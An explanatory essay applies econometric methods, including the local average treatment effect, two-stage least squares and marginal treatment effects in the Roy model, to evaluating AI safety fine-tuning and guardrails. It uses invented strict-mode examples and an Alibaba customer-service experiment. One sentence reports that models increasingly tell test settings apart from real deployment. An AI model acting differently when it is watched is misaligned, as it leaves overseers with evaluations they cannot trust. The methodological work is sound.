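# Local average treatment effects and Roy-model treatment effects in evaluations of AI safety fine-tuning

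## Safety-tuned models, guardrails and users who choose

Safety fine-tuning is further training of an AI model to make its responses less harmful. A guardrail is a filter, router, warning or rule that a company places around a model to prevent harmful use or output. The effect of either varies from user to user, so an evaluation's result depends on which users it covers. Many users can also decide whether to have the safer version.

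Econometricians have worked on this problem for half a century, studying college degrees, job training and other things that people choose. *Instrumental Variables with Unobserved Heterogeneity in Treatment Effects* (Mogstad and Torgovitsky, 2024) reviews the two traditions that came out of that work. In 1994, Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist showed how to estimate the average effect among people whose choice changes in response to an offer or incentive. From 1999 on, James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil modelled the choice itself, an approach economists trace to a 1951 paper by A. D. Roy, and examined how the effect varies from the people most willing to take the treatment to those least willing.

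### What counts as the treatment

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, sorts technical safeguards by the stage at which developers apply them. During training, developers use methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns from the ratings. They also train models to refuse dangerous requests. At deployment, they add classifiers and similar guardrails that make it harder for users to get harmful output. Little is known about how well these safeguards work in real use, partly because models and products change too fast for anyone to collect systematic data under realistic conditions.

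In econometrics, both kinds of safeguard are *treatments*. D = 1 denotes a user of the safety-tuned or guarded version, and D = 0 denotes a user of the alternative. The alternative needs as careful a definition as the treatment, because a filter may have a large effect compared with the same model unfiltered but very little effect compared with a rival product that has its own filter.

The choice between D = 1 and D = 0 can arise in several places. A chat product may have a strict mode that users switch on. A menu may list several models, some more heavily tuned than others. A deployer (a company that builds a product on someone else's model) may set a filter level for all its customers, who can accept it or leave. Those who leave can usually turn to a competitor or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, modify without the developer's oversight.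 Some deployers have less choice than it seems. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, notes that platforms which reach a model only through a provider's fixed interface cannot adjust how often it refuses. They can switch provider, but that changes capability, style, speed and cost along with the refusals, so the treatment is the whole bundle of changes.

In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had classifiers that detected requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and passed them to an older, less capable model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with safeguards lifted in some areas, and was available only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The system card that Anthropic (2026) published in September for the next version describes the same split, with the permissive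 form reserved for vetted people and organisations. Here D = 1 and D = 0 differ in the guardrail and little else, but the users also differ. Someone who goes through vetting to get Mythos probably does work that the classifiers obstruct, whereas more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered a fallback. A comparison of the two groups' experiences would therefore mix the effect of the guardrail with the differences between security professionals and the general public.

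### Potential outcomes

The standard way to state what an effect is starts from *potential outcomes*. Pick an outcome Y, for example whether a user suffers some specified harm in the course of a month. Each user i has two potential values of it: Yᵢ(1), what would happen with the treatment, and Yᵢ(0), what would happen to the same user without it. The effect on that user is the difference:

Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

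Nobody sees both terms for the same person, because someone who spent March with the strict mode on did not also spend March with it off. *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, EGAP's methods guide for researchers, therefore describes individual effects as unknowable, although one can form hypotheses about them and estimate averages. A study's *estimand* is the quantity it sets out to estimate, and four averages matter most here. E[ ] stands for an average, a vertical bar means "among those with", and Z = 1 marks users who are offered the treatment.

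- The average treatment effect, over everyone in a stated population: ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]
- The average effect on the treated, among those who take it: ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1]
- The average effect on the untreated, among those who do not: ATU = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 0]
- The intention-to-treat effect, of being offered the treatment whether or not one uses it: ITT = E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0], provided that chance alone decides who gets the offer

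If a share p of the population takes the treatment, ATE = p × ATT + (1 − p) × ATU. The three effects are equal when the treatment affects everyone the same way, or when its effect varies but is unrelated to people's choices; otherwise they differ. The ATT is the average benefit that current users of a strict mode would lose if the developer withdrew it. The ATU is the average benefit that non-users would gain if they used it too. The ATE compares a world in which everyone uses the safer version with one in which no one does, which may not be a choice anyone faces. Mogstad and Torgovitsky remark that for job training this amounts to comparing a mandate with a ban. The ITT is the effect of offering the treatment, so it depends on both what the treatment does and *take-up*, the share of users who receive it. EGAP notes that the ITT equals the ATE under perfect compliance.

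### Why users and non-users differ

Comparing people who use the safer version with people who don't can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot with an optional strict mode. For 800 of them, the monthly risk of a harmful episode is 4% without the mode and 3% with it. The other 200 are going through something difficult, and their risk is 30% without the mode and 15% with it. The mode lowers everyone's risk, and the ATE is a reduction of 3.8 percentage points.

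In this example, 400 people choose to switch on the guardrail. Only 20 of them are high-risk users if most of that group stays out, compared with 180 if most of it opts in.

| Percentage points | High-risk users mostly stay out | High-risk users mostly opt in |
|---|---|---|
| ATE | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| ATT | −1.7 | −7.3 |
| ATU | −5.2 | −1.5 |
| Users minus non-users | −8.2 | +3.5 |

The strict mode is the same in both columns. In the first, users have a harm rate of 3.6%, compared with 11.8% for non-users, so the mode appears to reduce harm by more than twice as much as it does on average. In the second, users have the higher rate, 8.4% compared with 4.9%, and an analyst might conclude that the mode is dangerous.

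A line of algebra separates what went wrong:

E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = ATT + ( E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] )

The term in brackets is the gap that would exist between the two groups if no one had the strict mode. It is −6.5 points in the first column and +10.8 in the second, large enough to obscure the effect in both. If an analyst removes this gap, the result is the ATT, which still differs from the ATE by (1 − p) × (ATT − ATU). This second discrepancy comes from *selection on gains*, meaning that take-up is related to the size of the effect on the person choosing. Adjusting for baseline risk, however carefully, will not remove it, because the average effect really does differ between the two groups.

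If the analyst could see who was at high risk, they could simply compare people with similar risk and then reweight. Records sometimes allow much of this adjustment. Kireyev studied whether people continue a conversation after a model refuses them, and for one model a raw gap of 21 points shrank to 3 after adjustment for the content and riskiness of the prompts. But logs contain what people typed and mostly omit what they intended, feared or had already tried elsewhere, which are all plausible reasons for turning a safety setting on or off.

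Economists usually expect positive selection on gains, meaning that people who benefit more from a treatment are more likely to choose it. In Mogstad and Torgovitsky's example of college, some people have an aptitude for abstract reasoning that pays off in the labour market only with a degree, while others would do equally well as welders or plumbers. Each knows more about this than any researcher does, so those who enrol tend to be those who benefit. For AI, the same reasoning predicts that people who worry about their own late-night conversations with a chatbot, or parents setting up a child's account, will be the ones to opt in and will have the most to gain. The right-hand column of the table shows this pattern.

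The analogy is weak in one respect, though. A student chooses college with their own earnings in mind, which the researcher also measures, but a safety evaluation often measures harm to somebody else. A guardrail takes a tool away from a person who wants help with a phishing campaign and greatly benefits the potential victims, so it prevents the most harm when applied to the users who most want to avoid it. Something similar can hold for harm to oneself if people in a crisis do not want a model that steers them elsewhere. Then those who need the treatment most stay out, as in the left-hand column. Taste also matters. In the user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reactions to guardrails depended mostly on whether the response met the user's expectations and seemed compliant, and less on why the user had asked. Theory alone does not settle which direction of selection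 dominates for a given safeguard, and both may well occur in the same user base.

### Effects on responses and effects on people

Much AI evaluation can observe both potential outcomes because it studies the model's response and not the user. An evaluator runs a prompt x through the tuned and untuned models and scores both answers. The effect at that prompt is the difference between the scores. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which concerns simulated survey respondents, treats the ability to observe the same subject under any treatment state as a major advantage of language models. Since models usually sample their answers at random, the same prompt sometimes draws a refusal and sometimes doesn't. A careful evaluator therefore runs each version several times and compares averages, which takes only more computing time.

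Effects at this level vary too, even in sign. In a test of *AgentGuard* (2026), a guardrail for AI coding agents, reviewers compared 300 runs with a baseline that lacked it, and counted 129 safety gains alongside 32 adverse effects. With the individual differences in hand, the open question is how to average them:

average effect on responses = Σ w(x) × [ score₁(x) − score₀(x) ]

where w(x) is the weight on prompt x. A test set full of attacks and a test set of ordinary homework questions can give opposite verdicts on the same pair of models, and neither need be wrong. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) handles this by weighting per-prompt differences between a fine-tuned model and its base by how common each kind of task is. Weighting cannot help if the model behaves differently under test, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that models now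 more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment.

The pairing also lasts for only one exchange. Once a user has read a refusal, their next message is a reply to it and has no counterpart in the conversation where the model complied. Later outcomes depend on whether the user rephrases, gives up, goes to another product, or acts on the advice. As with ordinary potential outcomes, an evaluation can observe what happens to that user after only one of the two responses.

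*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction between benchmarks, which assess model outputs against fixed test sets, and randomised trials, which measure effects on human behaviour, performance or wellbeing. Researchers cannot infer these effects from benchmark results by assuming that the two move together. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (2023) reports both output safety and user retention for a deployed chatbot. Two modified versions, one with safer responses than the original and one with less safe responses, each kept more of their users after 30 days than the original did.

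### A randomised offer

Ideally, experimenters would assign strict mode itself at random, and a developer can do that for some guardrails. Often it is impossible or pointless, because users can turn the setting off again or leave. The developer can still randomise the offer by showing a randomly chosen half of users a button that switches on strict mode.

An offer of this kind is an *instrument*, written Z, meaning that it shifts take-up, is as good as random, and affects the outcome only through take-up. Mogstad and Torgovitsky call these requirements relevance, exogeneity and exclusion. Relevance is easy to check by counting how many more people use strict mode in the group with the button. The coin toss ensures exogeneity. But a safety offer can violate exclusion. If the button comes with a paragraph on the dangers of confiding in chatbots, some users will read it, decline the mode and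 still behave more cautiously, so the offer will have affected their outcomes without changing their take-up.

Workplace studies of AI already use this design. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) treats random access to an AI assistant in Alibaba's customer service as an instrument for using it, because agents with access need not use it and those with higher customer ratings, for instance, may be less inclined to. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) does the same with randomly assigned licences for Microsoft's Copilot. Both concern productivity tools, which the employer wants workers to use.

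If 40% of the users who see the invented chatbot's button press it, and no one else has access, the ITT is 0.4 × ATT. That is −0.7 points if the high-risk users mostly stay out and −2.9 if they mostly opt in. In both cases the randomisation is flawless and the ATE is −3.8. The trial correctly measures the effect of the offer, which depends on who accepts it. Dividing the ITT by the take-up rate gives the local average treatment effect (LATE), the average effect among *compliers*, who are the users who take the treatment only if offered it. Drawing any conclusion about the users who ignored the button requires a model of why they ignored it. Such a model gives the *marginal treatment effect* (MTE), the average effect among users at a given level of reluctance.

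Literature searches up to December 2026 found no published study that estimates marginal treatment effects for an AI safety intervention. Kireyev comes closest, but estimates an ATT, the effect of refusals on whether users continue in the conversations where the model actually refused. The strict-mode example and all later applications of the MTE to safety tuning or guardrails are therefore worked out here from the econometrics, with invented numbers, and are not evidence about how any real system performs.

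## The local average treatment effect

An instrument easily recovers an average effect in two cases. If the treatment affects everyone equally, it does not matter who responds to the instrument. If nobody can get the treatment without the offer, as with the invented chatbot whose strict mode sat behind a randomly shown button, dividing the ITT by take-up gives the ATT. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) deals with the harder case, in which effects vary and some people obtain the treatment on their own. Many AI products fit this case. Suppose the chatbot now has strict mode in its settings menu, where anyone can find it, and a pop-up recommends it to a random half of users.

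### Four types of user

For each user, let D(1) be 1 if they would have strict mode on after seeing the pop-up and 0 if they would not. Define D(0) the same way for the same user without the pop-up. The two values have four possible combinations, and researchers now use the names that Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996) gave them in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*.

| Type | D(0) | D(1) | Behaviour in the example |
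|---|---|---|---|
| Always-taker | 1 | 1 | Finds strict mode in the settings anyway |
| Complier | 0 | 1 | Switches it on because of the pop-up |
| Never-taker | 0 | 0 | Dismisses the pop-up and carries on |
| Defier | 1 | 0 | Would have used strict mode, but the pop-up puts them off |

These types describe how a user responds to one particular offer. A never-taker for this pop-up could be a complier for another pop-up, such as one that offered faster answers in strict mode.

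A trial reveals D(1) or D(0) for each person and never both, so it cannot sort everyone into types. Papazoglou, Waddingham and Young (2025), in *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance*, set out what the analyst sees instead, assuming that there are no defiers:

| | Strict mode off | Strict mode on |
|---|---|---|
| No pop-up | Compliers and never-takers | Always-takers |
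| Pop-up | Never-takers | Compliers and always-takers |

A user who has strict mode on without having seen the pop-up must be an always-taker, and a user who saw the pop-up but has strict mode off must be a never-taker. All other users are in cells that mix compliers with either always-takers or never-takers.

### The assumptions and the proof

The theorem needs four assumptions.

- **Random assignment:** whether a user sees the pop-up is independent of D(0), D(1), Y(0) and Y(1).
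- **Exclusion:** the pop-up affects the outcome only by changing whether strict mode is on.
- **Relevance:** the pop-up changes average take-up.
- **Monotonicity:** D(1) ≥ D(0) for every user, so there are no defiers.

Imbens and Angrist combine random assignment and exclusion into a single condition. They point out that assigning the offer by a fair coin does not guarantee this condition, because the offer can still affect people in ways besides changing whether they take the treatment. The notation is also valid only if one user's choice does not affect other users' outcomes.

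The proof takes only a few lines. Under exclusion, a user's outcome depends on their treatment and on nothing else about the pop-up:

Y = Y(0) + D × [Y(1) − Y(0)]

Among users who see the pop-up, D equals D(1), and among the rest it equals D(0). Random assignment makes the average of Y(0) the same in both arms, so it disappears when one arm's average is subtracted from the other's:

ITT = E[ (D(1) − D(0)) × (Y(1) − Y(0)) ]

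The factor D(1) − D(0) is 0 for always-takers and never-takers, 1 for compliers and −1 for defiers. Writing π for a type's share of users and Δ for its average effect,

ITT = π(compliers) × Δ(compliers) − π(defiers) × Δ(defiers)

and, by the same argument with take-up as the outcome,

E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0] = π(compliers) − π(defiers)

Monotonicity removes the defiers from both lines. Relevance means that the second line is not zero, so one can divide by it:

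LATE = ITT / (change in take-up) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | D(0) = 0, D(1) = 1 ]

The always-takers and never-takers are in both arms in equal proportions, and since the pop-up doesn't alter their treatment, their outcomes cancel when the arms are compared. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* gives a simple example in which 20% of the people who get an offer refuse it, nobody without an offer has access, and the offer raises the average outcome by 40. The refusers contribute nothing to that 40, so the average effect on the other 80% must be 40/0.8 = 50.

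In the chatbot example, 800 of the 1,000 users had a low monthly risk of harm (4% without strict mode, 3% with it) and 200 had a high risk (30% without it, 15% with it). Suppose that 10% of users are always-takers and 30% are compliers, that half of each group is high-risk, and that all the never-takers are low-risk.

| | Share of users | Harm without pop-up | Harm with pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
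| Always-takers | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Compliers | 30% | 17% | 9% |
| Never-takers | 60% | 4% | 4% |
| Everyone | 100% | 8.4% | 6.0% |

The analyst sees only the bottom row and the rise in take-up from 10% to 40%, but can still recover the true effect on compliers by dividing −2.4 points by 0.3, which gives −8 points. The ATE in this population is −3.8 points, as before. The two effects differ because the pop-up reaches people who benefit more than average.

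What medical statisticians call a *per-protocol* analysis discards everyone who did not do what their arm of the trial intended. Here it would compare users who saw the pop-up and have strict mode on with users who saw nothing and have it off. Their harm rates are 9% and 8.3%, so a mode that helps every user would appear slightly harmful. This happens because the never-takers left in the comparison, who have low risk, are all in the second group. As Papazoglou and colleagues explain, dropping people according to what they chose loses the benefit of randomisation.

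### Describing the compliers

Nobody can point to a complier, but subtraction reveals a good deal about them as a group. Their share is the change in take-up, here 30%. Their average outcome with the treatment comes from the users who have strict mode on in each arm. With the pop-up, these are always-takers and compliers, and without it only always-takers, so

E[Y(1) | complier] = ( E[Y × D | Z = 1] − E[Y × D | Z = 0] ) / π(compliers)

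In the example this is (3.6 − 0.9)/0.3 = 9%. The matching calculation for users who have strict mode off gives the compliers' harm rate without it, (7.5 − 2.4)/0.3 = 17%. Imbens and Rubin, in *Estimating Outcome Distributions for Compliers in Instrumental Variable Models*, estimate the whole distribution of compliers' outcomes. A developer could use this to see whether strict mode prevents a few severe episodes or many mild ones. The method also partly tests the assumptions. If the subtraction gives a negative share of compliers with some outcome, and the share is too far below zero to be explained by chance, at least one assumption is false.

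The analyst can describe the compliers by replacing Y with a background characteristic in the same formula. If 25% of strict-mode users are under 25 in the pop-up arm and 10% are in the other arm, then (0.4 × 25% − 0.1 × 10%)/0.3 = 30% of compliers are under 25. The never-takers are easier to describe because the analyst can observe them directly in the pop-up arm. Their harm rate is 4%, compared with 17% for the compliers, so this pop-up reaches the riskier users. The effect strict mode would have on the never-takers is unknown because they never have it on.

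### When a pop-up does more than offer

Exclusion is the assumption most likely to fail for a safety offer, because the warning that comes with it can make even users who decline strict mode more cautious. If the pop-up changes everyone's average outcome by h in this way, the ratio becomes

ITT / (change in take-up) = LATE + h / π(compliers)

If the warning text affects risk directly, the resulting bias grows as the share of compliers shrinks, because the estimate divides by that share. Suppose the text lowers each user's risk by 0.3 points regardless of mode, and the true effect on compliers is −8 points. The estimate is −9 points with 30% compliers, but −18 points if the pop-up persuades only 3% of users. Most pop-ups persuade few people, so this bias is a practical concern.

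The developer could remove much of the problem by showing the control group the same warning without the button that turns strict mode on, so that the two arms differ only in how easy the mode is to reach. The LATE would then measure a slightly different effect, that of strict mode among people who have already seen the warning.

Random assignment can also fail, even when the random-number generator works properly. A developer may want the pop-up to appear when a conversation turns to self-harm, but then the users who see it are at higher risk than those who don't. Randomising only among users whose conversations trigger the pop-up solves this problem but narrows the study population to those users. If the developer randomises by session, the same person can see the pop-up on Monday and be in the control group on Tuesday while still remembering the warning. And if the pop-up makes some people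 stop using the product, the developer can no longer observe their outcomes, and the remaining users in the two arms are no longer comparable.

Even when the pop-up clearly changes take-up, the trial may estimate the LATE too imprecisely to be useful. The margin of error on the LATE is roughly the margin on the ITT divided by the complier share. With the same number of users, a pop-up that changes take-up for 3% of them gives a margin of error about ten times as wide as one that changes it for 30%.

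### Defiers

Monotonicity fails if the pop-up annoys someone out of using strict mode. A user who already had it on might resent being lectured and turn it off, or decide that the company is watching. If strict mode is available only through the pop-up, this cannot happen, since nobody has it to begin with. Papazoglou and colleagues give the same argument for medical trials that withhold the treatment from the control group. Once the mode is in the settings menu, defiers are possible, and the ratio misses the effect on compliers by

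ITT / (change in take-up) − LATE = [ π(defiers) / (π(compliers) − π(defiers)) ] × [ LATE − Δ(defiers) ]

Mogstad and Torgovitsky point out that the bias in this formula, which Angrist, Imbens and Rubin derived, is a product. It is therefore large only if there are many defiers relative to the net change in take-up *and* strict mode affects them differently from compliers. They illustrate this with a study of whether having a third child takes mothers out of paid work. The instrument is whether the first two children are of the same sex, since parents are then more likely to have another, but a couple who wanted two boys would be defiers. The estimated effect on employment was about −0.13, from a 6-point change in the share having a third child. If 2% of families were defiers with an effect of −0.24, the true effect on compliers would be −0.16, which is close to the estimate.

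The bias could be larger for a safety pop-up, because the defiers could be the people with the most at stake. Suppose that the pop-up persuades 15% of users, all low-risk, to turn on strict mode, which lowers their monthly harm by 1 point each. It also irritates 1% of users, all high-risk, into switching the mode off, which raises their monthly harm by 15 points each. The bias is (0.01/0.14) × (−1 + 15) = 1 point, so the estimate is exactly zero even though the mode helps everyone. Imbens and Angrist noted this possibility in general terms. The ITT is also zero, which is correct because the pop-up prevents as much harm as it causes, but it would be a mistake to read zero as the effect of strict mode.

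Take-up data alone cannot rule out defiers, because a 14-point rise could mean that 14% of users complied or that 15% complied and 1% defied. Imbens and Angrist therefore call monotonicity fundamentally untestable and ask for an argument for it in each application. In their example of a likely violation, two officials screen applicants for a social programme. If one official admits more people, monotonicity requires that official to admit everyone the other would have admitted, which is unlikely when the two weigh several criteria differently.

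A similar case can arise inside an AI product. Suppose a developer randomly assigns each request to one of two classifiers, which decides whether to send it to a guarded model. Classifier A flags 5% of requests and classifier B flags 8%. If B is the same classifier as A with a lower threshold, it flags everything that A does, so monotonicity holds. If B is newly trained, it may well pass some requests that A would have flagged, and those requests are defiers. The developer can run both classifiers on the same request to observe both values of D, then count the defiers and leave them out. An economist studying officials cannot do this, because only one value of D is visible when a person makes the choice.

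### The Alibaba experiment

*Generative AI in Action* (July 2026 version) uses this design at scale. The experiment tests an AI assistant that helps customer-service agents with their work. It does not test safety tuning or measure harm, but it is useful here because agents could choose whether to use the assistant, its effects varied sharply, and there is enough data to examine both.

For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired agents a tool that read a customer's complaint, diagnosed the issue and drafted a solution. Agents could send the draft, edit it or ignore it. The other 3,045 agents had no access. On an average day, agents with access used a suggestion in 29% of their chats, but 17.9% never used one and 6.2% used one in every chat.

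| Outcome | ITT (access) | LATE (use) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the issue (log) | −0.082 | −0.323 |
| Length of chat (log) | −0.011 | −0.042 |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that are 1 or 2 | −0.012 | −0.054 |
| Customer returns with same issue within 3 days | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Each LATE is about four times the ITT, because access raised use by 0.254 for the measures of speed and 0.228 for the ratings-based measures. The change of −0.323 on the log scale means agents identified the issue in about 28% less time. Customers were somewhat happier, but just as likely to come back with the same problem.

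Use in this study is a share of chats and not a yes-or-no choice, so "complier" needs stretching. Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Two Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, worked out what the ratio measures when treatment comes in varying amounts. With no use at all in the control group, it comes to

Σ uᵢ × Δᵢ / Σ uᵢ

where uᵢ is the amount by which access raised agent i's use, and Δᵢ is the average effect on that agent per unit of use. An agent who uses the tool in 60% of chats counts three times as much as one who uses it in 20%. The figures in the table also describe a move from no use to use in every chat, which few agents made.

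Dividing people into users and non-users would be a mistake for strict mode, because the pop-up could lead an occasional user to leave it on all week. That person's outcome would change while their D stayed at 1, so exclusion would fail.

Alibaba's researchers tested the exclusion assumption on agents who had access to the tool but never used it. If access matters only through use, it should have no effect on these agents. The results for speed are reassuring because the estimated effect of access on their time to identify an issue is +0.010 (standard error 0.019), far from the −0.082 for all agents. The results for customer ratings are much less reassuring. The paper correctly reports no significant effect among these agents, but the estimate is +0.039 (standard error 0.030), almost the same as the +0.042 for all agents. If access raised every agent's ratings by 0.039 without any use of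 the tool, almost none of the 0.184 credited to using it would remain. The test is too imprecise to tell whether it did, so the result on ratings depends more on the exclusion assumption than the result on speed does.

The averages also don't show the large differences between agents. The researchers divided agents into fifths by the ratings they received in the four weeks before the experiment.

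| Earlier ratings | Share of chats with AI use | Effect of access on rating | Effect of use on rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | +0.812 | +2.144 |
| Second | 25.3% | +0.185 | +0.636 |
| Middle | 21.9% | +0.076 | +0.321 |
| Fourth | 18.0% | −0.024 (not significant) | −0.126 (not significant) |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | −0.283 | −1.514 |

The agents who gained most used the tool most, which is positive selection on gains. The best agents used it less than half as often as the worst, and still did worse with it than without it. With access, their customers were 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same issue, or 4.1 points per unit of use. The researchers suspect that the tool disrupted a routine that worked well. Agents handle two or three chats at a time, and top agents who used the tool spent longer in other chats and replied more slowly in the later stages,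 after the tool's role had ended. Over-reliance seems unlikely because they seldom accepted its suggestions.

Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean. The researchers sorted agents into fifths by the same earlier ratings that the regressions use as a baseline, and an agent who was lucky with customers in January will tend to get lower ratings in February with or without AI. Comparing treated and control agents within each fifth would cancel this out, but the regressions in the paper adjust for fixed differences between agents and between days, and list no separate change over time for each fifth. The raw ratings of agents with access rose from 2.18 to 2.98 in the lowest fifth and fell from 4.01 to 3.85 in the highest, much as regression to the mean would predict. The increase in returning customers is firmer evidence of a real decline among top agents, since the researchers didn't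 sort agents by that measure.

### Two-stage least squares

Most researchers estimate the LATE with *two-stage least squares* rather than by dividing one difference by another. This method first predicts take-up from the instrument, then regresses the outcome on predicted take-up. With one yes-or-no instrument, one yes-or-no treatment and no other variables in the regression, it gives exactly the same estimate as the ratio. Mogstad and Torgovitsky warn that this equivalence is "remarkably specific" to that setting, although empirical papers routinely describe much more complicated estimates as LATEs. They also cite a survey in which over 40% of studies used several instruments.

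Control variables cause trouble when the chance of receiving the offer depends on them. Two-stage least squares then relies on the part of the offer that a linear function of the controls, X, does not predict. Call that part Z̃. The numerator of the estimate splits in two:

E[Y × Z̃] = E[ Cov(Y, Z | X) ] + E[ Y × E(Z̃ | X) ]

The covariance term makes the desired comparison, between users who have the same X but differ in whether they got the offer. The other term is zero only if the linear function equals the probability of an offer at every value of X. Otherwise the contributions of always-takers and never-takers no longer cancel, and the estimate depends on how much harm each group suffers as well as on the treatment's effect.

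In an invented example, a developer scores users' risk as 0, 1 or 2, with equal numbers at each score. It shows the pop-up to 20%, 80% and 20% of these groups, focusing on the middle one because another team already handles the highest. The pop-up raises take-up of strict mode from 10% to 40% in every group. Monthly harm is 2%, 4% and 12%, and strict mode has no effect on anyone. An analyst who controls for the score as a single linear variable will estimate that strict mode reduces harm by 5.6 percentage points. A straight line fitted to 20%, 80% and 20% is flat, so the regression doesn't adjust for how seldom high-risk users saw the pop-up, and it attributes the lower harm among users who did see it to strict mode. Controlling for a separate indicator for each score removes the error.

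That is easy with three groups, but with dozens of characteristics, giving each combination its own indicator leaves very few users in each, and the estimates become erratic. Under simple randomisation, where every user has the same chance of seeing the pop-up, a linear control cannot introduce this bias and only improves precision.

When an instrument has more than two values, the two-stage least squares estimate can also depend on how the analyst codes the instrument and how many people receive each value. Mogstad and Torgovitsky illustrate this with payments for taking a treatment. Take-up is 5% with no payment, 20% with $10 and 35% with $50. The people whom $10 persuades gain 1 unit on average, and those who take the treatment only for $50 lose 1 unit. If a third of participants are in each arm, the estimate is −0.2 when the analyst enters the dollar amount as the instrument and 0 when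 each arm has its own indicator. If half get no offer, 40% get $10 and 10% get $50, the estimates are about 0.05 and 0.36, even though the treatment and people's responses to the payments are the same.

Combining different kinds of offer also makes monotonicity harder to satisfy. Suppose some users see a pop-up and others get a discount for using strict mode. Monotonicity across all the combinations requires that one of the two offers be at least as persuasive as the other for every user, so it fails if some users respond only to the pop-up and others only to the discount. Mogstad and Torgovitsky describe a weaker condition, under which each offer encourages take-up when the other is held fixed. With two yes-or-no offers and an indicator for every combination, this condition prevents negative weights on any group's effect, provided that the offers are not negatively correlated. They are negatively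 correlated if the developer gives each user either the pop-up or the discount but never both. Analysing the two offers separately, each against users who received neither, gives one LATE for each offer's compliers, but each estimate uses fewer users.

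## The Roy model and the marginal treatment effect

A developer who has measured the LATE of one offer usually wants to predict the effect of another, such as a bigger discount, a new default or a rule that applies to everyone. To do that, the developer needs a model of why people accept or refuse a treatment, and Roy's model is the simplest.

### From Roy's model to a choice rule

Roy imagined a community in which each person can live by hunting or fishing and picks whichever pays them more. In potential-outcomes notation, D = 1 if Y(1) > Y(0) and D = 0 otherwise. This rule implies that everyone who takes the treatment gains from it and that nobody who declines would have gained, so the ATT must be positive and the ATU must be zero or negative.

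Real choices involve more than the outcome a researcher happens to measure. Some people turn down a degree that would raise their pay because they hate studying or can't find the fees. The *generalised Roy model* therefore adds a cost, C, which covers money, effort and dislike. Heckman and Vytlacil, in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects, and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, start from a version with three equations:

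Y(1) = μ₁ + ε₁

Y(0) = μ₀ + ε₀

C = μ_C(Z) + ε_C

The μ terms are averages among people with the same observed characteristics, and the ε terms are personal deviations that the analyst cannot see. Z is something that changes the cost of treatment without affecting the outcome in any other way, as tuition fees might. A person takes the treatment if Y(1) − Y(0) − C is at least zero, which rearranges to

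μ₁ − μ₀ − μ_C(Z) ≥ ε_C − (ε₁ − ε₀)

The left-hand side is the same for everyone with the same characteristics and the same Z. The right-hand side, V, varies from person to person and is high for people with unusually large costs or unusually small gains. The same argument works if people act on a guess about their own gains.

For strict mode the outcome is harm, so the gain is the harm avoided, and the costs include refusals of legitimate requests and the trouble of finding the setting. A user who wants help with a phishing campaign doesn't value the harm avoided. The model can still include that user, because it requires only that a single quantity V, whatever it consists of, determines the order in which people take up the treatment as it becomes more attractive. People need not choose based on the outcome in the study.

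V has no natural units, so economists replace it with its rank. *Resistance*, U, is the share of people whose V is lower than a given person's, and it runs evenly from 0 to 1. The same conversion turns the left-hand side into P(Z), the share of people who take the treatment when the incentive is Z. The choice rule becomes

D = 1 if U ≤ P(Z)

If P is 40%, the least resistant 40% of people take the treatment. In *From LATE to MTE*, Cornelissen, Dustmann and colleagues (2016) describe the rule as comparing the encouragement a person receives with their unobserved distaste for the treatment.

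In this notation, the marginal treatment effect at resistance u is

MTE(u) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | U = u ]

People with U = 0.4 are undecided when the incentive is strong enough to bring in 40% of the population, which is why the effect is called marginal. As Cornelissen and colleagues recount, Anders Björklund and Robert Moffitt introduced the idea in 1987 in a model that assumed normal distributions, and Heckman and Vytlacil later developed ways to estimate it without that assumption. Each set of observed characteristics has its own curve, although the notation here omits those characteristics.

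The slope of the curve shows how people select into treatment. If they differ mostly in costs unrelated to their gains, the curve is flat. If they choose based on their gains, the people most willing to take the treatment benefit most.

An invented version of the strict-mode example gives the curve some numbers. As before, the mode lowers monthly harm by 15 percentage points for high-risk users and by 1 point for low-risk users. Suppose that the share of high-risk users declines steadily with resistance, from 40% among the most willing to zero among the most reluctant. Then

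MTE(u) = −6.6 + 5.6u

in percentage points. The most willing users avoid 6.6 points of harm on average and the most reluctant avoid 1 point.

### Reading the curve off a slope

Nobody can observe U. An analyst can observe take-up and outcomes under incentives of different strength, though, and this turns out to be enough. Suppose the developer gives users discounts of random size for keeping strict mode on, so that P varies from one group to another. In a group with take-up p,

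E[Y | P = p] = E[Y(0)] + ∫₀ᵖ MTE(u) du

The first term is the average outcome if nobody takes the treatment. The integral adds the effects on those who do, namely everyone with resistance between 0 and p. Because chance decides the discounts, each group contains the same mix of people, and E[Y(0)] is the same in all of them. Differentiating with respect to p gives

dE[Y | P = p] / dp = MTE(p)

This method is called *local instrumental variables*. In the example, average harm is 7.008% when take-up is 40% and 6.965% when it is 41%. The extra 1% of users lowered the average by 0.043 points, so the mode must have lowered their harm by about 4.3 points each. This matches the curve's value of −4.3 just above u = 0.4.

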